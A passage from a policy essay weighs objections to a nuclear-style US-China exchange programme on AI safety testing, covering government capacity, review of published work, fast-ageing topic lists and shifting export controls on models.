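Companies will send people to some meetings. Contributors to the Singapore document came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. But that meeting produced a public list of research priorities, which is much easier for a company to support than a private session on how it tests its models. For the cyber workshop, engineers from government testing bodies might be a better choice than company staff. They know less about how the leading models work, but they could use public models for everything on the permitted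 list.

The governments may not be ready to supervise such a programme. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes both as lacking the "bureaucratic scaffolding" to develop and implement AI agreements. In the 1990s the American interagency group could rely on the Energy Department, which had owned nuclear weapons laboratories for decades and knew what was secret. An AI group would need both people who can test models and people with the authority to decide what a rival may learn.

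The second objection is that requiring engineers to get approval to discuss a published paper would slow them down without protecting anything. AI researchers publish far more than weapons designers do, and American and Chinese scientists have worked together extensively without a government programme. Bucknall and colleagues found that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American researchers on AI safety. Officials could exempt public material, as the American Energy Department already does for foreign visitors, except on subjects it considers sensitive.

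That exemption would remove much of the review work but not the hard part. Both sides can read published papers at home, so a meeting adds value largely through tacit knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which published tests give misleading results. A remark like that may be the most useful thing an engineer says all week, but a reviewer could not have seen it beforehand.

Discussions based entirely on published work may not need a programme on the nuclear model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety "an important first step", and argues that joint research might succeed even if other initiatives fail. An open forum needs less approval and is harder to portray as a secret channel for espionage, a charge that helped to end the laboratory programme. A programme on the nuclear model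 would be better suited to topics that the scope lists as "needs approval".

The last objection is that an AI topic list can go out of date within months. The nuclear programme could keep nearly the same list throughout because the physics of plutonium did not change. Casper and colleagues estimate that downloadable models are 3 to 12 months behind the best private ones. An ability that officials exclude in January because only private models have it may be available to anyone by the end of the year. Berkeley Lab's 60-day review of a visitor from a sensitive country would take up about two-thirds of a three-month gap.

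A list can also become too permissive. A method for getting the most out of a weak public model may be harmless when officials approve it, then become dangerous when a much stronger model appears. Tests also become less useful as models improve, because once nearly all models get full marks, the results no longer distinguish between them.

The rules can change even faster than the models. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the American government restricted foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from public access. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable but not on the more capable Mythos 5. A workshop scope that permitted "publicly available American models" would have changed meaning twice in about a month.

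Officials could address some of this by naming the exact models and tests an exchange may use and having every approval expire after a set period, perhaps three months. They could also agree on events that trigger an earlier review, such as the release of a downloadable model that solves most of the test problems. During the review, the engineers could continue working on the statistics and report forms, which would still be useful however capable the models became.
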